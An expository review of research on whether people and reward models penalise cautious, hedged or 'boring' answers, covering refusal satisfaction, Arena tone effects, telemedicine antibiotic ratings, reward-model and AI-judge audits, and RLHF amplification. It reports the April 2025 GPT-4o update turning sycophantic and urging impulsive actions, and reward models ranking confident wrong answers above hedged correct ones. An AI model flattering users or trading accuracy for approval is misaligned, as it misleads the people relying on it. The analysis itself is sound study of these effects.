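A recent experiment suggests that people can prefer a made-up answer to an admission that the AI can't answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. This order held in every group that saw refusals. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but average satisfaction across all responses remained slightly below that of a group that saw no refusals. This is some of the most direct evidence for the strong form of the penalty when the dull answer is "I don't know". However, the experiment measured satisfaction with single answers rather than choices between two, and a person who doesn't realise that an answer is made up has no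 reason to mark it down.

### Users who leave

Users can also show displeasure by ending the conversation. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large collections of chat logs to compare how often users sent another message after a model refused a prompt and after it answered a nearly identical one. He limited the analysis to prompts that moderation software scored as at least slightly risky, since these produce most refusals.

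The logs covered 15 models, and Kireyev could make precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. One estimate, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, was positive but far from certain. Kireyev attributes it to users who kept retrying refused requests.

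The requests that models refuse differ from the ones they answer, which is a problem for the Arena figures. Comparing near-identical prompts removes this problem. Kireyev points out that the method could also measure the effect of hedging, since a model may hedge on one occasion and not on another.

Whether a user continues the conversation is a poor measure of satisfaction with a dull answer. A person who asks about a three-day cold and is told that rest and fluids are enough may leave because the question is settled. An answer that recommends a five-step regimen invites further questions about doses and timing. A developer who treated longer conversations as a sign of quality would therefore reward the regimen even if every user were happy with both answers.

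### Neutral and enthusiastic answers

Arena's operators have studied how much style affects votes, mainly because they want the site's rankings to reflect substance. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) adjusted the rankings for answer length and for formatting such as headings and lists. According to the version of the post now on Arena's site, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

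The operators later added emojis and tone to the adjustment. For Arena's 2025 post on sentiment control, they had one of Google's Gemini models sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. They defined neutral as "calm, factual, straightforward, objective, minimal emotion", which is how most people would deliver advice to rest and wait. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Very positive answers, defined as extremely enthusiastic and encouraging, beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

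A 64% win rate implies a reward gap of about 0.58, twice the gap for expressing uncertainty in HH-RLHF. This comparison overstates the effect of enthusiasm if the models that wrote cheerful answers were also better models. To address this, Arena's operators estimated the effects of tone and of each model together in a separate regression. Positive answers still had an advantage and neutral ones a disadvantage, whether or not the analysis included formatting. The operators caution that the study is observational and that positive answers may be better in ways they didn't measure.

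They also suggest that neutral answers may seem disengaged, especially on creative or open-ended tasks. A flat tone suits a question about paracetamol better than a birthday poem, so the penalty could be smaller for medical advice. Enthusiasm is also separate from confidence, novelty and actionability, since an assistant can warmly say that it doesn't know or cheerfully recommend going to bed early. If users mainly dislike the flat delivery, a developer could fix the problem without changing the advice.

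### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In the first of two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

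The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more specific. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI still considered the data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the new reward and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish ratings showing how much the thumbs data contributed.

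User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tested it on a small number of users, with positive results for their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used ChatGPT. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, which it later described as the wrong call.

The episode is good evidence that a model can please users and still be worse for them, but weaker evidence that users penalize dull answers. OpenAI's second account is about agreement and emotional validation, and includes nothing about hedges or caveats. It lists "urging impulsive actions" among the model's faults, which is the opposite of advising someone to wait. A user about to resign in anger might well give a thumbs-up to encouragement and a thumbs-down to advice to sleep on it. But OpenAI did not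 report whether the model learned to encourage impulsive actions from user ratings or from some other part of its training.

### Patients who leave without a prescription

Doctors faced a version of this problem long before AI assistants did. Viruses cause most colds, and antibiotics don't work against viruses, so a doctor's correct advice is often to go without one. In 2018, Cleveland Clinic researchers led by Kathryn Martinez studied how patients rated remote visits for respiratory infections. The study covered 8,437 visits with 85 doctors, according to Healthcare Dive. Two-thirds of the visits ended with an antibiotic, 15% with another drug and 18% with no prescription, according to NEJM's summary for clinicians.

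*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) is a later study from a company that trains its clinicians to avoid unnecessary antibiotics. It covers 47,695 rated video visits by adults with bronchitis or an upper respiratory infection, excluding patients with another condition that might call for an antibiotic. The table gives the share of patients in each study who gave the top rating.

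| Study | No prescription | Another drug | Antibiotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez and colleagues | 72% | 86% | 91% |
| Kambam and colleagues | 92.4% | 95.6% | 97.7% |

We can compare these ratings with votes by pairing a random patient from the antibiotic group with one from the group without a prescription and checking which of them gave the top rating. With ties split evenly, the visit without a prescription would win about 40% of the time in the 2018 study and 47% in the later one. These win rates are similar to many of the effects in preference datasets, even though the patients had their own health at stake.

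In the 2018 study, the gap in ratings between an antibiotic and no prescription was 19 points, and the gap between some other drug and no prescription was 14. Patients seem to have valued getting something to take, even if it wasn't an antibiotic. This is among the best evidence that people reward actionability. Some of that preference is reasonable, because the other drugs may have helped. In the study by Kambam and colleagues, they were most often treatments for symptoms, such as cough medicines and nasal sprays. Patients who left without a prescription may also still have been given something to do, since the doctor could have recommended rest, fluids or something from a pharmacy.

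The remaining difference, between an antibiotic and another drug, is harder to defend. Kambam and colleagues chose two conditions for which antibiotics are never appropriate, yet patients still rated antibiotics slightly higher than anything else. Compared with no prescription, the odds of a top rating were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic and 1.55 times as high with another drug, after adjusting for factors such as diagnosis, patient age and type of clinician. This resembles the strong form of the penalty, with medical guidelines rather than patients' opinions determining which treatment was correct.

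There are several reasons for caution:

- Nobody assigned the prescriptions at random. Doctors who prescribe readily may also be more agreeable in other ways, and patients who insist on a drug may be the ones who give a bad rating when they don't get it.
- Ratings reflect more than the advice. In a related study of remote visits, which typically cost $49, the two main influences on satisfaction were receiving a prescription and using a discount coupon, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Prescriptions and perceived value*. A patient who pays $49 to hear "rest and wait" may be objecting to the price.
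- Almost everyone in the later study was satisfied. Kambam and colleagues themselves question whether differences among ratings this high are meaningful.

However, 2.4% of patients without a prescription gave one-star ratings, compared with 0.14% of those given an antibiotic, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Most patients accepted the dull answer, but a small group strongly objected to it. If users of AI assistants behave similarly, thumbs-down data would exaggerate how much people in general dislike dull answers, because those with strong feelings are the most likely to click.

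### Whether an explanation helps

The clinicians in the later study had taken a course that used role play to teach them how to explain why an antibiotic wasn't needed. The gap in ratings was much smaller than in the 2018 study but did not disappear. Clinicians can evidently withhold a prescription and still get excellent ratings, since patients who received no prescription in the later study gave the top rating slightly more often than patients who received antibiotics in the 2018 study (92.4% against 91%).

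It is less clear that the explanations were responsible. Kambam and colleagues had no comparison group of untrained clinicians, and they note that patients with these two conditions may have been less likely to expect a prescription. Visits lasted nine minutes on average, and each additional minute was associated with about 3% higher odds of a top rating, with or without a prescription. If that effect were causal and continued at the same rate, a doctor would need about 15 more minutes to make up for prescribing nothing instead of a drug other than an antibiotic, and about 30 more to make up for not prescribing an antibiotic.

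Results for children were more encouraging. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) reports that longer visits were associated with better ratings only when the doctor did not prescribe an antibiotic, as one would expect if doctors spent the extra time explaining. Paediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and were still more likely to get five stars. Specialist knowledge or a better manner with parents could account for this.

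A physician blogging for NEJM describes an earlier study that compared immediate, delayed and no antibiotics, alongside an effort to educate patients. Patients who received an immediate prescription were more likely to be very satisfied, although their illnesses turned out no differently. The physician acknowledges that some other studies found no link between antibiotics and satisfaction.

Ratings may also change what doctors do. Kambam and colleagues cite surveys in which clinicians named fear of a poor rating as one reason for prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. Martinez told NPR that ratings encourage doctors "to do things that are not medically necessary" (quoted in *Are physicians overprescribing antibiotics to get higher ratings from patients?*, Becker's Hospital Review). Doctors can resist that incentive out of professional duty, but in an assistant trained on ratings, only the other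 rewards its developer includes, if any, can offset it.

### Lay readers and physicians on the same answers

Patients might give better ratings if they could recognise good advice, so it helps to know how far their judgement differs from a doctor's. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers. The researchers then showed 96 members of the public a random selection of doctors' answers, accurate AI answers and less accurate AI answers, without saying which was which. These people were not ill, but the researchers asked them to imagine they were the patient.

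| Rating by the public | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (out of 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The public rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and were no less willing to follow them. The three groups of answers averaged 40 to 47 words, so length doesn't explain the result. People found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and some of those the researchers published contain typing errors and clumsy sentences, so the public may have marked the doctors down for poor writing.

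The accuracy labels are also uncertain. An AI answer counted as less accurate if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers may have been doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew they were judging an AI, and they rated its answers significantly lower. Six other physicians, who compared AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy. Some answers labeled less accurate may therefore have been better than that, and the public's ratings of them more reasonable.

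Shekar and colleagues did not report separate ratings for answers that referred patients to a doctor, and their examples show that the doctors' answers can't simply be treated as the dull ones. A patient with constant headaches after a brain injury asked how to diagnose a nerve condition. The doctor told her to see her regular doctor or a neurologist first, while the AI described the examinations and scans involved. But on a question about medical marijuana and heart medication, the AI was the one that advised consulting a healthcare provider. When someone asked whether lung surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, the doctor gave a firm "no" and explained why. The AI sounded less certain and contradicted the doctor's explanation, saying that surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed".

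## Audits of reward models and AI judges

A person who sees two versions of the same answer soon notices what the researcher changed, and may react to the change only because it is obvious. This is one reason most studies of raters compare answers that differ in several ways. Reward models don't have this problem, because they score each answer independently and give the same text the same score every time. An auditor can add "I'm not sure, but" to the start of "Rest, drink plenty and wait" and measure how far the score falls. The advice is identical, so correctness can't explain the fall.

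An audit measures what a model has learned, which may differ from what raters prefer. Its percentages also differ in meaning from win rates among people, because a mild preference among raters can produce a win rate of zero in an audit. Suppose raters choose a hedged answer over an otherwise identical plain one 43% of the time. A reward model that learned this exactly would score the hedged answer 0.28 lower, and so rank it second in every such pair. To find out how much a hedge matters, an auditor has to compare its effect on the score with the effect of something else, such as whether the answer is right.

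### Early audits of confidence

Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in four preference datasets and also tested the reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on them. They had the model score replies that stopped before giving the answer. For "What is the capital of Palau?", a reply might be only "I think it's". Across 183 question-reply pairs built from 30 common phrasings, plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

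Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording implies that the plain version should win 99.7% of the time. In the model's training data, the plain version won only slightly more than half the time. The incomplete replies probably account for much of the difference, since training on whole answers gives a model little basis for scoring half a sentence. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same model on complete answers. When both versions were wrong, the model scored the plain one above the hedged one in 61% to 73% of pairs, depending on the set of questions. The model was therefore biased against hedges, but much less consistently than the early scores suggest.

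*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of stating confidence as a number. The study took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test in which one answer in each pair is known to be better, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. An instruction before the question explained the scale. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones were from 0 to 3. The main results cover one conventional reward model and one model trained by direct preference optimization, which can also score answers.

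Without the added line, both models usually preferred the better answer. When the researchers compared two copies of an answer that differed only in the confidence number, the models consistently favoured the copy with high confidence. This is reasonable for a good answer, but they did the same for bad answers, where a low number would have been more honest. When the better answer had a low number and the worse one a high number, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the line.

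This result may not apply to ordinary hedges, because people rarely end an answer with a rating like "Confidence: 2". Fein and colleagues also noticed, when planning a similar test, that some reward models give higher scores to particular numbers. They used the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead, and measured the correlation between each model's preferred label and whether the answer was correct, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The five models they tested scored between 0.00 and 0.35, so even the best model's preferred labels were only weakly related to correctness.

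### Hedged answers against wrong ones

Their main test of hedging is the most thorough of the audits here. Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one of which led the RewardBench 2 rankings at the time. The fourth came from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth was the old OpenAssistant model. The questions came from four sets:

- GSM8K-MC contains school maths problems.
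- MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects.
- BigBench contains a mixture of reasoning tasks.
- PlausibleQA contains questions with especially believable wrong answers.

The researchers worded each answer in two ways. One version began "The answer is", and the other began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". This produced four kinds of answer, which they thought an unbiased and competent reward model should rank as follows:

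r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Here r is the score, C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and U marks added uncertainty. A direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged incorrect one and a direct incorrect one.

A model can reasonably score direct correct answers above hedged ones, because these questions have known answers and a well-informed person would not need to hedge. The model is at fault if it scores a direct wrong answer above a hedged version of the same answer, or above a hedged correct answer.

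Fein and colleagues report that all five models had the first fault, significantly preferring direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. The only exception in the breakdown by question set was on PlausibleQA, where the AllenAI model scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time. At the other extreme, the largest Llama-based Skywork model did so on fewer than 1% of the maths problems. As explained above, such a low figure means that the bias is consistent, not necessarily that it is large.

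Comparing hedged correct answers with direct wrong ones shows how large the effect of hedging is, because a direct wrong answer wins only if that effect outweighs the advantage of being right. The table gives simple averages over the four question sets. The penalty is the published figure, and the first column is that penalty plus the win rate of hedged correct answers.

| Reward model | Direct correct beats direct wrong | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Penalty for the hedge (points) | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong |
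|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 50% | 40% | 9.4 | 34% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 59% | 28% | 30.6 | 5% |
| Skywork, Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 76% | 53% | 23.1 | 13% |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 75% | 52% | 22.6 | 26% |
| Skywork, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 46% | 27.1 | 5% |

On average, the hedge lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points, from about 66% to 44%, a relative drop of roughly a third. The paper's text gives the 22.6 as a percentage, but the figures for each model show that the drop is in percentage points.

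Across the five models, a correct answer with a hedge lost to a plain wrong answer more often than it won, which is the strong form of the penalty. The three larger models preferred the correct answer in about three pairs out of four when it had no hedge, but in only roughly half when it included a few words of doubt. In the 2023 study of sycophancy, the reward model behind Claude 2 had shown a similar weakness with bare corrections.

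A model could have a good reason to mark down a hedge if it could identify the answer as correct and the doubt as needless. Fein and colleagues checked this by separating the questions on which a model had ranked the direct correct answer above the wrong one from those on which it had not. In the second group, the hedged version of the correct answer should have scored higher than the direct version, because the model had not ranked the correct answer above the wrong one. The four newer models still scored the direct version higher in 79% to 100% of cases, again with the exception of the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, which did so in 24%. For the most part, then, the penalty had little to do with whether a model could identify the correct answer.

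The type of question did matter. Averaged over the four newer models, a hedged wrong answer beat a direct one on 3% of the maths problems and 25% of the PlausibleQA questions. Doubt is more natural about an obscure fact than about a sum, and the models may have learned this. Hedges might do even better on questions nobody could answer with certainty, such as which day a cold will end, but the audit included none.

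The audit also tested just one phrase, always at the start of the answer. Lambert's "prefix bias" could therefore explain part of the result, since a model whose scores depend heavily on openings might also mark down a harmless one such as "Thanks for asking". The phrase also expresses doubt about the speaker's own knowledge, the kind of uncertainty that people in the studies of human advisers disliked most. A range, as in "Most people start to feel better within one to two weeks", might not have lowered the score. An auditor could easily test both possibilities by moving the hedge to the end of the answer and by replacing it with a range.

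### When developers correct for length

The hedge added only seven words, but extra words can now lower an answer's score. Older reward models tended to score long answers higher, so developers trained newer ones on data chosen to remove that bias. Fein and colleagues tested newer models on school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one of almost 480 words.

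The OpenAssistant model had an extreme form of the old bias and was evidently rewarding length. It scored the short correct solution above the wrong one 49.5% of the time, about chance, and the padded correct solution above the wrong one 83.7% of the time.

The newer models had the opposite bias. The AllenAI model chose the correct solution 81% of the time when it was short but 56% when it was padded. The accuracy of the three Skywork models fell by between 7.5 and 14 percentage points. Padding is a good reason to rank a correct solution below a shorter correct one, but not below a wrong one.

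How this correction affects dull answers depends on how many words they need. "Rest, drink plenty and wait" is short, so it should benefit when a developer removes the bonus for length. "That depends on whether your tablets contain paracetamol" is longer than "Yes, go ahead", so it could do worse. Length is unlikely to explain much of the penalty for hedging, though. The newer models lost 15 points on average from about 300 extra words, but about 26 from the seven-word hedge. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions, but the gap is wide.

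### Reward models and the people they imitate

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models, AI judges and people evaluated the same pairs of answers, and the results often differed. This is a good reason not to conclude that raters dislike hedges intensely even if reward models, which learn from raters, penalize them heavily.

Their pairs isolated five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, rewrite an answer to contain more of it. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so any polish from rewriting affected both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The four reward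 models were all trained on the same preference data, which Skywork had assembled from several sources.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Disagreement varied widely by feature. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority on only 13% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs.

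Jargon is the most relevant of the five features, because technical language makes an answer sound expert without making it more accurate. Reward models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Reward models also chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. A researcher who audited only the reward models and assumed that they reflected human taste would have wrongly concluded that people don't mind jargon and like padding.

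The results also cast doubt on win rates from ordinary preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. When rewriting isolated the effect of jargon, the win rate fell to 20.9%. Answers with jargon may tend to be better informed in other ways, or the training data may have included more technical questions, where technical terms are useful. Either way, the ordinary data suggested a slight preference for jargon when its isolated effect was a penalty. The modest penalties for hedging in preference datasets could be misleading in the same way, and the true effect could be larger, smaller or reversed.

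The 39.4% is less solid than the gaps in overall choices, because the human majority was often narrow. The researchers measured agreement by scoring a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two-thirds, after removing ties and three-way splits. Random choices between the two answers would have averaged 75%. The actual averages were 72% for length, 74% for agreement with the user and 77% for jargon, so on many pairs there was hardly any human preference for a reward model to contradict. People agreed more about lists (81%) and vagueness (86%), but the three judges of vagueness were on the research team and knew what they were testing.

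The study shows that the step from votes to scores can add a bias or enlarge one. It doesn't show that reward models dislike hedges more than people do, because none of the five features is a hedge. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models turn slight imbalances in the data into strong rules. Some biases may not come from raters' tastes. All five models in Fein and colleagues' audit were more accurate when the correct option appeared in certain places in a list, and it is hard to see which human preference would teach a reward model that. Skywork's newer models also learned from data that people and AI systems had curated together, so human votes are only part of what shaped them.

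The OpenAssistant model learned largely from human comparisons, yet it had the smallest penalty for hedging of the five. This also suggests that the harsher penalties in newer models don't come straight from raters. The evidence is weak, though, because the model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

### AI judges, action and novelty

Hedging concerns only the first of the three suspected preferences. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct audit evidence on the other two, actionability and novelty. Its software searches for biases in AI judges without a researcher having to suggest them, and the biases it listed include "action bias" and "novelty bias".

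The search starts from a list of seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and involves two language models. One is the judge under test. The other, which the researchers call the teacher, rewrites answers and diagnoses mistakes. Each round has three steps:

1. The teacher takes pairs from RewardBench and rewrites the worse answer in each to appeal to a known bias, while keeping its conclusion. A wrong answer might become longer or cite an authority.
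2. The judge compares the pairs and explains its choices. When it picks the worse answer, the software asks it to justify itself at greater length. The teacher then reads the justification and names the bias that it thinks led the judge astray. The software merges names that mean the same thing.
3. The teacher uses each new bias to rewrite the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a separate set of 620 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. If the judge makes more mistakes than it did on the original pairs, the bias counts as valid and joins the list for the next round.

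The researchers ran up to four rounds on each of seven judges and found between 14 and 48 biases per judge. Rewriting the wrong answers raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average.

For the smallest judge, the teacher defined action bias as a tendency to favour action "even when inaction might be the more prudent choice". The definition was based on an example in which the judge preferred specific instructions to an answer that urged caution and professional guidance. Boring but correct answers such as "rest and wait" and "see a doctor" face almost exactly this problem. Novelty bias was a tendency to favour innovative solutions over well-established ones that might work as well or better.

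The definitions fit the question well, but the evidence behind them is weak. Lai and colleagues published test results for one judge, Qwen3-8B, on the 14 biases that passed validation. Its error rate rose from 36.7% on the original pairs to 40.5% after the teacher rewrote the wrong answers to appeal to action bias, which is about 24 more mistakes in 620 pairs. A closely related bias towards "actionable information" added about 32 mistakes. These effects are plausible, but even very small increases were enough to pass validation. "Moral licensing" passed with a rise of 0.4 points, or two or three pairs, although the judge's error rate on the unchanged pairs moved by 0.5 points between rounds. Novelty bias was also discovered for this judge but is not among the 14, so it may have failed validation.

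The test questions also fit the definitions poorly. JudgeBench consists of problems in mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge, and inaction is never the correct answer to a maths problem. Most of the rise for action bias came from the logic problems. The teacher may simply have made the wrong solutions sound more practical, or more persuasive in general, since its instructions allowed small changes to improve clarity and persuasiveness. Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues, who rewrote both answers in a pair, Lai and colleagues rewrote only the wrong one. Lai and colleagues also didn't compare the results with those of a neutral rewrite.

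Length also accounts for some of the effect. In a separate check on RewardBench, rewriting raised one judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, and cutting the rewritten answers back to their original length lowered it to 27.9%. A second judge's error rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1%. These figures probably overstate the role of length, because cutting off the end of an answer can also make it less convincing.

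A language model produced the labels after being told which answer the judge chose and asked whether a cognitive bias was to blame. Some look like explanations invented afterwards. The list for the smallest judge includes both novelty bias and familiarity bias, as well as preferences for both complex and simple explanations. A judge could favour novelty on one question and familiarity on another, but then neither would be a general tendency. The meaning of a label also changes between judges. For a Llama model, "action bias" was a preference for answers that give a direct solution over answers that require the user to take an action, which is nearly the reverse of the definition above.

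Some cases of action bias are unrelated to dull correct answers. About a quarter of RewardBench tests safety, where the better response to a dangerous request is often a refusal. For another judge, the teacher described action bias as a preference for detailed steps "even when such information might be dangerous". Preferring such steps to a refusal is a different mistake from overlooking good advice to wait.

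The judges were small, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and several performed close to chance even before any rewriting. Within one family of models, the number of biases fell from 48 to 27 to 19 as the models grew. To see whether larger judges shared the weaknesses, Lai and colleagues built a harder test from ten of the biases. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original test to 74.7% on the new one, while that of Doubao-Seed-1.6, a ByteDance model from 2025, rose from 11.9% to 20.4%. The rates on the new test are high partly because the researchers kept only pairs that had already fooled another strong model twice. They also didn't report results for action or novelty separately. The results suggest that changes of style can lead some AI judges to choose wrong answers, and that a bias toward action or novelty may be among the reasons.

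A simple, more direct audit would have AI judges and reward models score pairs of equally correct answers. In one pair, one answer could advise patience and the other offer a plan. In another, one could give standard sleep advice and the other a sound but little-known tip. None of the audits described here did this, and they also left out referrals and clarifying questions.

### Whether AI judges are harsher than people

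*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) is the main study of how AI judges treat hedging. It introduced EMBER, a test of whether wording about certainty changes a judge's verdict, both when the judge scores one answer and when it compares two. All the judges in the study, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing either confidence or doubt, but more strongly for doubt.

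Zhou and colleagues found the same order in the OpenAssistant model's scores, with plain statements first, confident ones second and hedged ones last. Human votes in the four datasets roughly followed it too. The agreement suggests that an assistant would learn to drop its hedges, but would not learn to say "I'm certain", whether its developer used human raters, a reward model or an AI judge.

It is harder to say whether AI judges penalize hedges more than people do, because none of these studies showed the same hedged answers to both. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the two on other features. Their three AI judges, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose the more agreeable version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges also differed widely from people on length and vagueness. If hedging followed the same pattern, AI judges would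 penalize it more than people do, but a judge that favors agreeable answers would not necessarily penalize expressions of doubt.

American adults who rated chatbot screenshots in 2026 rated hedged correct answers and confident wrong ones about equally, but they could hardly tell right from wrong. In a roughly comparable test, the three larger reward models in Fein and colleagues' audit scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one in 50% of pairs on average. But these models distinguished right from wrong answers about three-quarters of the time, so the hedge cancelled a much larger advantage for correctness than it did with the human raters.

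This suggests that the reward models penalize hedges more than people do, although the two studies used different questions, wording and scoring methods. A researcher could make a proper comparison in an afternoon by giving the answers in the 2026 screenshots to several AI judges and reward models.

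## Whether the penalty reaches the trained model

A low score for dull answers affects users only if training changes what the assistant writes. In theory, a small difference in score can have a large effect, because the last stage of RLHF pushes a model towards its highest-scoring answers. The evidence from real models is more mixed. Older models sounded more certain after feedback training. But current models still refer people to professionals in most answers about mental health, and they recommend little when a case needs no treatment.

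### How training enlarges a small gap

In RLHF, β sets how strongly training discourages drift from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each answer. With that measure, the best possible trained model follows a simple formula:

new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Here r is the answer's score, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

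new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

If raters choose a dull answer over a lively one 43% of the time, the score gap is −0.28. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, training reduces the odds of the dull answer from 1 to e^(−2.8), or about 0.06, so the trained model gives it about 6% of the time. With β at 1, the model would give the dull answer 43% of the time, as often as raters choose it. With β at 0.05, it would do so less than 0.5% of the time.

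The result also depends on how often the model gives the dull answer to begin with. A model whose training data included a lot of standard advice about colds might start out giving the dull answer 95% of the time. The same training, with β at 0.1, would lower that to about 54%.

Training enlarges the reward for being correct as well. In the earlier example, correctness was worth 0.85 and liveliness 0.28. If a model starts with three equally likely answers and β is 0.1, the result is:

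| Answer | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively and correct | 1.13 | 33% | 94% |
| Dull and correct | 0.85 | 33% | 6% |
| Lively and wrong | 0.28 | 33% | 0.02% |

The trained model almost never gives either the dull answer or the wrong one. When no lively correct answer exists, as when someone asks which day a cold will end, it chooses the dull answer over the lively wrong one 99.7% of the time. This kind of training enlarges differences in score without changing their order, so it produces the strong form of the penalty only if the reward model already scores the wrong answer higher. Some reward models do this when the correct answer contains a hedge.

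The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the reward model has learned the gap exactly, and that no other reward is involved. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Direct preference optimization aims for the same optimum under similar assumptions. The 6% therefore illustrates how much a mild preference could shift a model's answers, and the shift in a real assistant might be much smaller.

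### Base models and models trained on feedback

The most direct test is to compare a model before and after feedback training. Zhou and colleagues did this with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained on human feedback. They gave each one multiple-choice questions, mostly with instructions to show how certain it was. The first two versions hedged more often than they used confident phrases. Only the version trained on human feedback used confident phrases more often, so feedback is a likelier cause than the example answers. Meta's Llama 2 models showed a similar reversal, but their chat versions had gone through both kinds of training, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

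The bias against hedges in human votes was small, but under the formula it could still lead to a large drop in hedging. In the datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters chose hedged texts over confident ones roughly 46% to 48% of the time. If a base model hedges in 60% of the replies that express either doubt or certainty, training on such votes with β at 0.1 would lower that share to between about 23% and 40%. OpenAI and Meta used other votes, so this shows only that the two findings are compatible in size.

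The comparison did not control for correctness, and confident wording is more justified when a model is right more often. The reversal also wasn't universal, since the smallest Llama 2 chat model and Anthropic's Claude Instant, two of the nine public models in the same study, still hedged more often than they expressed certainty. When the prompt didn't ask about certainty, only about 5% of answers contained any hedge or expression of certainty. The models mostly made plain statements, which also did best in the votes.

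*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compared finished models. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than the other models, and Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. The researchers called this preliminary evidence that RLHF may raise assertiveness faster than quality. But the two models had different base models, and Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores. The main difference in training was that Llama 2 generated new answers during training and learned from their scores. Because both developers used human preferences, the result is more about how they used them than whether they did.

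The sloe gin question from that study also shows why confidence and actionability need separate treatment, since a model can sound assertive without being reliably useful. Llama 2 normally warned that making the drink might be illegal and that some recipes contain toxic ingredients, and it gave no recipe. When instructed to be assertive, it agreed enthusiastically to help, but added that it was always best to consult a medical professional before drinking any alcohol.

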